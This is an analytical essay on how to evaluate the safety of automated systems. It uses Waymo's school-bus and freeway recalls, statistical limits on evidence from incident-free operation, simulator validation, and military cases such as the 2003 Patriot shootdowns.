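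The August release may also not have been the only cause. Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop for the bus at all, which doesn't fit a fault that makes a waiting car set off too soon. Atlanta's schools have reported nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If any of those happened before the August release, the cars already had some other problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, asks why Waymo had not dealt with the fault before the public complaints if it was old, and how it got through testing if it was new.

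### Whether to keep driving during school hours

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed to ask whether the company had taken its cars off the roads during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. It believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

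The refusal had some merit. The restriction would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including the busiest hours, and many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers.

Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers is hard to check, though. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident of this and that its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Settling the matter would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same city. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

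Waymo also had less drastic options. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route around stops. After the flood, Waymo restricted its service the same day because of a single event with nobody on board, but it did not do so after 19 recorded violations near children. The flood restriction presumably lost it far fewer rides than restricting service over the violations would have. It would have been more cautious to halt service in Austin during school hours, at least until the company had shown that the fix worked there.

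Early in December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed the test. Such a test can show that a car fails to recognise a certain make of bus, but it is too short to reliably reveal an occasional error. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, a test with 100 encounters has about a 90% chance of showing no violation. A car park also has no oncoming traffic or impatient drivers. On 19 December a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

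### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The clearest sign of a second cause came on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

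The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. Another car passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, as did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

It would be easy to blame the assistant and order more training. Going through the system part by part shows how much an investigator would still need to learn first:

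| Part | What happened | What investigators need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The car stopped, in daylight and clear weather | How well its cameras showed the lights and stop arms |
| Model | The software asked for help | Why it could not settle the question itself |
| Interface | The question allowed a simple "No" | What the assistant could see, and for how long |
| Person | The assistant gave the wrong answer | Whether four cars driving past made the signals seem inactive |
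| Procedure | The car drove on after one answer | Whether Waymo requires a second check near school buses |
| Rule | Waymo kept operating during school hours | Who could have ordered a halt, and on what evidence |

Waymo should change the interface if the video was blurred, or the staffing if the assistant was handling too many cars. In both cases, it might also protect children by designing the car to stay put until its own cameras showed that the arms had folded in, whatever an assistant said. But a car with a faulty view of a parked bus might then block the street, which the feature for priority vehicles was meant to prevent.

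The November fix changed how the software ranked waiting against clearing the way. Waymo's description of it does not suggest that it would have stopped a car from acting on a wrong answer. The fix may therefore have worked as intended while violations continued for another reason. Almost six weeks earlier, on 3 December, NHTSA had asked about the assistants' role and their criteria for letting a car proceed. In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the cause, and the cause of another violation on 14 January.

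### Testing whether a remedy worked

The natural check is to wait and see whether the events stop. How long to wait depends on how often they used to happen. If events occur independently at a steady average rate, then

chance of no events = e^(−rate × exposure)

where e is about 2.718. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, so two a week is a fair round figure. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two clear weeks would be e^(−4), or 1.8%. Two clear weeks would therefore be good evidence that something had improved. But if the fix had only halved the rate, the chance would be e^(−2), or 13.5%, which is far too high to rule out. Three clear weeks would bring that down to 5%. To be equally confident that the fix had removed more than 90% of the events, Waymo would have to wait 15 clear weeks.

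Those weeks have to be school weeks. Buses don't stop for pupils during the holidays, so exposure is zero and two weeks at Christmas would be clear whether or not the fix worked. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November. If Austin's schools closed for the week of Thanksgiving, the next two weeks included only one week of school, and the chance of both being clear without a fix was 13.5%. Counting encounters with stopped buses would measure exposure more accurately, since the number of cars on the road changes too.

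People usually change a system after an unusually bad period, and a more ordinary one tends to follow regardless. If the hospital normally has five unanswered alarms a month and had ten in March, April will probably look better even if the change is useless. The hospital should compare April and the months after it with the whole previous year.

Austin's figures allow a rough test of the November fix. The district had recorded 14 violations by 5 November. If most of them came after the August release spread in mid-September, that is about two a week. Between 20 November and mid-January the total rose from 19 to 24. (Blad gives 23 for late January.) That is five violations in about five school weeks, leaving out three weeks for holidays. If the rate had not improved, the expected number would be ten, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 7%. This is weak evidence that violations became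 rarer, but the cars were clearly still committing them.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March", according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes Reuters and the technology site TechCrunch.

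"Most" refers to a share of incidents, not a rate. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 14 school weeks after it. More than half would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen from 2.5 to 1.8. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential. The filing does show that many cars passed school buses illegally after they had the fix.

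Waymo's reply, if complete, is strong evidence about a later period. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November. At Austin's winter rate of one violation a week, 20 weeks without any would be practically impossible, and even if the rate had since fallen by 90%, the chance would be only 13.5%. So the November 2025 fix may have been inadequate while a later change by Waymo worked well, and it would be useful to know what that change was. The absence of citations is more convincing in Austin, which has cameras, than in Atlanta, where Koopman says reports depend on someone seeing the violation.

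### The freeway closures

The formula assumes that events are independent, but Waymo's freeway events were not. On 11 April 2026 one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

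Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall in June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

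The problem recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide and issued another recall before it had a permanent remedy. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, notes that California had banned the cars from its freeways before the recall.

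The 13 spring events took place on only three days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so the seven events of 18 May are closer to one event than to seven. If all 13 events in five and a half weeks are counted separately, two weeks without an event would look like convincing proof that the problem was fixed, because the chance of that happening if nothing had changed is less than 1%. If each of the three days counts as one event, that chance is about one in three. When all the cars in a fleet run the same software, evaluators should compare the number of closures the cars got wrong with the number they met.

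Even a long period without incidents doesn't prove that a fault is fixed. If no car entered a closed lane between 25 June and 1 October, the June remedy went 14 weeks without an incident, long enough to pass most tests. The later incidents may have a different cause, or the cars may have met kinds of closure they had not met in the summer. A new software release may also have undone part of the remedy, much as the August 2025 release created the school-bus fault. Tests for an old fault therefore have to continue for as long as the software keeps changing.

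The number of vehicles in each recall says little about how serious the fault is or whether it is spreading:

| Filing | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, recall of December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless systems |
| Flooded roads, recall of May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |
| Freeway construction, recall of June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation systems able to use freeways |
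| School buses, query of November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles under inquiry |
| Closed freeway lanes, recall of November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

NHTSA's letter acknowledging the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also gives 3,871, the number of vehicles that had the software. At most 13 of them entered a closed zone in the events that Waymo listed. The number rose to 4,488 in November because it included the sixth generation, and probably also because the fleet grew. The school-bus query covers fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, perhaps because Waymo has since retired some of the cars.

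On the day of the second freeway recall, Waymo also recalled the same 4,488 vehicles because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them by hand. It had already fixed that fault. The school-bus fault also involved a car that stopped correctly and then set off too soon. The two faults may have nothing else in common, but an investigator using Leveson's method would ask what else can make a stopped car set off, such as a remote assistant's answer or a gap in the traffic. Each cause could then be given a regression test before it leads to a failure on the road.

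## How much operating experience a claim about rare harm needs

Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses about twice a week, so a few weeks without an incident counted as evidence of improvement. Deaths are far rarer, so a fleet can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. Similarly, an automated gun at a gate can operate for months before it first fires at a bystander.

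### The limit when nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n occasions without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, evaluators set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

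95% upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, which is not an estimate of it.

Suppose the military base wants to show that the guard and the gun together mistake fewer than one civilian car in 10,000 for an attacker. The guard and the gun have to get 30,000 cars right in a row, which takes 100 days at 300 cars a day. If they make one mistake, the base needs about 47,000 cars in all to support the same claim. Even a system twice as good as required, with a true rate of one mistake in 20,000 cars, has only a 22% chance of passing the 30,000-car test.

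The calculation also assumes that the next 30,000 cars will be like the last, that someone notices every mistake, and that nobody changes the system during the count.

### The miles needed to compare deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Other claims need far more, except where the events are common:

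| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. To show a 5% reduction in deaths, a fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles. If it really caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and has fallen since.

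Kalra and Paddock, who assumed a small test fleet, concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", at least before selling the cars. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman still estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would take about 20 years to drive 300 million miles. By June 2026, its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

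### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The 95% figure implies three serious or fatal crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

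The result then depends on how the 58 was estimated. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes, but they make no such correction for serious injuries. They also count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles.

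The comparison ignores who was at fault. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. That study found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Peer review can test the method, but the company still supplies the mileage. Lin and colleagues, who proposed the evaluation contract, therefore want independent replication where possible.

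Teoh and colleagues at IIHS came close to providing it. They built their own human benchmark, though they too had to use Waymo's mileage. Over about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, they found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own.

The two benchmarks differ much more within a single city. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, so they still found its rate 76% lower than the human one, compared with 90% on Waymo's page. Anyone quoting the size of the benefit should say which human benchmark they are using.

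Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries, since about half of the driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, drawn from several companies, and in 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82% as well. This is a good answer to the suggestion that its cars crash as often as human drivers do and have fewer injuries only because they are empty.

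Critics also object that the comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers and, as Koopman points out, cars much older than Waymo's. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared 25 million Waymo miles with claims against recent models only, and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. That largely answers the objection about old cars. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

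Professional drivers may also be a higher standard. A report from Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this claim is wrong. Waymo's published miles come from other cities, so any such comparison has to separate the effect of the drivers from the effect of the streets.

### What the miles show about deaths

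Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died. Waymo's death rate has to include this rider because the human rate includes people killed by their own mistakes.

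The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which would put human drivers in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The figures on Waymo's page imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries. If the fatal crash involving the motorcyclist is among them, between one and three were fatal.

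| Fatal crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but one crash more or fewer would decide whether the result passes the usual 5% test. A small sample with no crashes is even weaker evidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes by the end of 2024, when human drivers would have been expected to have about one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo reported in its June update that its cars had been in no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have been expected to have 1.2. Such a fleet would have had a 30% chance of that result.

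Later deaths will change the count. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's figures don't yet cover Dallas. The Waymo may have been unable to prevent the death, but excluding such cases would, for a fair comparison, require judging fault in thousands of human crashes too.

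### Whether old miles still count

Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software. The company argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown, and that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for learning whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it doesn't show that the version installed last week is safe. For example, the update that made Waymo's cars drive around stopped school buses reached a fleet that had already driven more than 100 million miles.

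Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, or about 17 million a month, so a version in use for one month would cover about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, between three and four serious ones, and 0.4 fatal ones. Waymo would have 11 injury crashes at its usual rate. A version that doubled that number would probably stand out within the month, but one that doubled deaths would not.

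Evaluators can give less weight to miles driven on the previous version, for example by counting ten of them as one mile on the new version. The weight should depend on what changed. The old miles keep almost all their weight if the only change is a new map colour on the passenger's screen, but may keep very little if the system has a new way of predicting what other vehicles will do. No formula gives the right weight, so engineers have to justify their choice with regression tests and an account of which parts of the system the change can affect. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve each release, and uses the crash figures to check afterwards that the reviews are working.

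### What a good average can hide

Suppose a self-driving car has 82% fewer crashes than human drivers almost everywhere, but 20 times as many in one situation that makes up a thousandth of its miles. Its overall crash rate would still be 80% lower than the human rate. Few people would notice the difference between 82% and 80%, even though the extra crashes might all involve children near school buses.

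Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymos' own mistakes were mostly stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One Waymo drove onto a freeway by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

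Nothing touched the Waymo in that crash, so the company's comparison would exclude the crash even if it had happened on an ordinary street. Police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit, so the exclusion keeps the counts for Waymo and human drivers consistent. But both counts omit some of the harm a badly stopped car can do.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that driverless cars make mistakes people would not, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the important comparison is between how often the cars make such mistakes and how often people do dangerous things. That is mostly right for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but the company also has to find the uncommon situations and test each one separately. If a car encounters 300 stopped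 buses without a violation, the rule of 3 ÷ n shows only that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem long before driverless cars. The most critical systems on an airliner are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies of the system running day and night.

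In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways to reduce the testing needed. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this also required too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million hours. But two teams may mishandle the same difficult case, and tests can't establish that the failures are independent without observing the very rare joint failures.

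A human supervisor raises the same problem. Suppose the gun misjudges one car in 1,000 and the guard, working alone, also misjudges one in 1,000. If the guard goes along with half of the gun's mistakes, both will misjudge one car in 2,000. The rate would be one in a million only if their mistakes were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible,

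chance of a further s hours without failure = t ÷ (t + s)

where t is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 100 clean days at the gate, the chance of another 100 is one half, and the chance of ten clean years is under 3%. Anyone who is more confident than this must have reasons other than the clean record.

### Bringing in other evidence

Those reasons can enter the calculation as a prior, a probability assigned before the system goes into use. Suppose a regulator considers only two possibilities, that a car causes a fifth as many deaths as human drivers or twice as many. A hundred million miles without a death are about seven times as likely if the car is the safer one. A regulator who was 80% sure beforehand that the car was safer would now be 97% sure, while one who was 20% sure would now be only 64% sure.

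Bayesian inference can justify a decision long before 275 million miles if the prior rests on sound evidence other than the road miles themselves. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes people have, but it can't cover the kinds that only software would cause. Strigini and others have since developed a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

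Near misses are another source, since there are many more of them than crashes:

expected crashes = near misses × share of near misses that become crashes

Evaluators need to know that share, and it has to stay the same from one system to another. Counts of hard braking don't meet this condition. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake for them, so if it narrowly misses them by luck, the near miss won't be counted. Evaluators can instead measure the gap between road users directly. Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko (2006) used the time between one car leaving a spot at a junction and another reaching it, and extrapolated from the shortest times to zero, which means a collision. Their method assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same pattern as close calls. For test cars, developers can also simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken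 over, which assumes that the simulation correctly predicts how other road users would have reacted.

Near misses are useful even when nobody knows what share of them become accidents. Nobody could have estimated from the United crew's escape in 1974 how often airliners would hit that mountain, but the escape did show where a crash could happen.

The third approach is to count less severe events. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) took this approach with 6.1 million miles, enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. The approach assumes that the ratio of minor to serious crashes is the same whether a person or an automated system is driving.

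Waymo's figures show that the ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes isn't exactly the same for its cars as for human drivers. Human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 with any injury. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but it reports three. Missing police reports may explain part of the difference, because Waymo can't classify a crash as serious without one. The mix of crashes also differs. Jang found that driverless cars have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one car turns across another's path.

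The extrapolation was too pessimistic here, but it can also be too optimistic. In San Francisco in 2023, a vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. A count of the robotaxi's minor collisions would not have predicted that it would drag someone trapped beneath it.

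## War, disaster and other conditions that cannot be staged

A robotaxi company can gather more evidence by driving more, but a military base can't arrange a night of real attacks to see how its guns and guards would cope. A hospital can't cause an earthquake to find out whether its alert still works with 800 injured people in the corridors. Such conditions can be impossible to reproduce for four reasons, and what evaluators can still test depends on the reason.

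Some events would be wrong to stage. For example, evaluators may not drop grenades near real refugees to see how a defensive weapon behaves around them. They can use dummies, or volunteers who are never in danger, but how reliable the evidence is then depends on how realistic the substitutes are.

Other events are too rare or too large to stage. An earthquake might cut the hospital's network, delay its laboratory and fill its wards within an hour. The hospital can rehearse each problem separately, but the harm may come from their combination. Late blood counts, for example, matter little on a quiet night, when nurses have time to check on the patients themselves.

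War also involves an opponent who adapts. Unlike a flood, an enemy will study a weapon's software to find its weaknesses. If attackers learn that the guns at the gate respond to speed, they will drive slowly, and the earlier test results will lose much of their value.

Finally, people in real danger may act differently. A guard in a drill knows that the car will not explode. Real fear might make the same guard fire too early, freeze or pay closer attention, and asking the guard beforehand won't reveal which. This is probably the hardest of the four to get around, because people in a drill don't believe they may be about to die.

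### Losing sight of the refugees

The counter-drone example from Elands and colleagues involves all of these difficulties. In a civil war, insurgents are harassing a village, and the villagers flee towards a compound run by UN soldiers. Radar then detects dozens of small drones carrying grenades towards the compound. The soldiers can shelter in armoured buildings, but the refugees are in the open, and a drone shot down above them could kill them. The commander sends up a drone to watch the crowd, so that she can fire only at attacking drones that are away from the crowd.

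Then her picture disappears. She can keep firing manually without knowing where the refugees are, cease fire and let the drones through, or switch the counter-drone system to automatic. The system is designed not to attack drones above people and can still receive data from her drone, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic. The first refugees will soon reach the compound and won't find shelter at once, so ceasing fire would also put them in growing danger.

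The base could have tested manual fire with practice drones over a field of moving dummies, and cut the operator's picture partway through. A crowd walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 90 metres in a minute, so the last picture soon becomes useless. The test would show whether operators realise this and stop, but not where frightened people run when grenades explode overhead.

The other two choices have to be compared with ceasing fire, which is easy to leave out of a test plan because it looks like doing nothing. Engineers can measure what a grenade does to an armoured roof, and soldiers can time how long it takes to bring 200 volunteers under cover, but nobody can measure how the insurgents would react on noticing that the firing had stopped.

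Automatic mode offers the most to test. The base could run it over dummies at dusk, in smoke and under trees. The base should also degrade the data from the commander's drone, since whatever cut off her picture may affect the system's data too. If the insurgents are jamming the link, the system may be using positions several seconds old, and the base needs to know whether the system would hold fire or carry on as if the data were current.

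The insurgents may also notice that the system spares drones above people, which would give them a reason to fly over the crowd. The rule that protects the refugees in one attack could then draw drones towards them in the next. Simulated attacks along fixed routes would not reveal this, however many were run.

If the system's model of the world doesn't cover the situation, Elands and colleagues want the human operator to take over and decide whether to continue. In this case the operator has just lost her view. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed: freedom to choose, ability to influence the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. The operator still has the first two, but she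 has lost much of her understanding of the situation. The base should therefore test the handover with the operator's screen blank.

### Simulators, exercises and war games

A simulator can run a drone attack 10,000 times, varying the wind, the crowd and the number of drones, without hurting anyone. Its results follow from the assumptions programmers put into it, so evaluators have to validate it, which means showing that its output matches reality closely enough for the decision at hand.

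Engineers check the simulator's parts first. They measure how fast real drones fly in wind, how often the radar loses one behind a building and how far grenade fragments travel, and compare the measurements with the simulated values. Then they use the whole simulator to predict the results of live trials that have not yet taken place. Trials they used to adjust the simulator can't test it, for the same reason that a model's training data can't test the model.

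Suppose the simulator predicts that the system will stop 90% of drones, and in live trials it stops 36 out of 40. The rates match, but with only 40 drones the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. A simulator that overestimated the rate by ten points might still have passed. Running the simulator a million times would give the simulated rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it wouldn't make the simulator more accurate.

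Evaluators can validate a simulation only for conditions they have data on. If the live trials used at most ten drones in daylight, they give little support to a simulated attack by 60 drones through smoke. In the larger attack, the radar might confuse drones that fly close together, or the system might run out of ammunition, and nobody has measurements of these conditions to compare with the simulation. A hospital's model of an earthquake has the same limitation if nobody has recorded how its staff work during one.

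Simulation beyond the validated range is still useful for finding faults. If the simulated system fires over the crowd, engineers can work out why and check whether the real one would do the same. A run that shows no faults is much weaker evidence about the real system. Simulation can also show which unknowns matter. If automatic fire does better than ceasing fire whether the refugees run or freeze, the commander doesn't need to know which they will do.

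Live exercises use real equipment and soldiers, so they can reveal problems that nobody programmed, such as two units each assuming that the other is watching the crowd. But they are expensive, short and deliberately safe. If the crew completes 60 exercise engagements without firing over the dummies, the error rate could still be near 5%, by the rule for clean records. That limit applies only to exercises. The rate in a real attack may be higher, and no formula can calculate it from the exercise rate.

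Practice targets may also differ from real ones. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that the United States had only one type of full-sized aircraft target for testing air defences, a drone version of the F-4 fighter, and would run out of these drones. A system that recognises F-4s reliably may do worse with an aircraft that looks different on radar.

In a war game, people play both sides and respond to each other's decisions. This is the best of these methods for studying an opponent who adapts, because a team that wants to win will look for tricks the designers missed. An opposing team would probably think of flying over the refugees within an afternoon. War games can also reveal that two officers each believe they have the final say. But war games don't measure how often anything happens. If three of four opposing teams fly over the refugees, the trick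 is easy to think of, but that doesn't mean insurgents have a 75% chance of using it. The base could take the idea from the war game, explore it in simulation, and then check the most worrying results in a live exercise.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

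Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

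On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre. According to an account of the official findings in the AI Incident Database, the centre made the same mistake, labelling the jet's path as a missile track, and the pilot died.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the coalition also made 41,000 flights in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The system's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack.

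In a hypothetical example, the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, so 41,000 flights produce about four false missiles. If there are also nine real missiles, almost a third of the missiles shown on the display are actually friendly aircraft. If there are 900 real missiles, fewer than one in 200 are. Trusting equally accurate software is therefore much more dangerous when real missiles are a smaller share of the traffic.

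Exercises were unlikely to include a shooting like these. Patriots shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, and at that rate an exercise with 500 flights would have had only about a 2% chance of one. But exercises had revealed one of the causes. Mode IV, the encrypted system that identifies friendly aircraft, had performed poorly in many of them, and the board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

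Much of what went wrong with the Tornado could also have been discovered in peacetime. The left column of this table comes from the British inquiry, and the tests are suggestions made for this section.

| What went wrong | A test that might have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad | Replay recorded flights of friendly aircraft returning to base |
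| The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about | Cut each power supply on the ground and see whether a warning appears |
| Crew training had not focused on false alarms | Include friendly aircraft with broken transponders in drills |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | Hold an exercise without it |
| The Tornado's return route took no account of the batteries | Compare planned routes with a map of the batteries |
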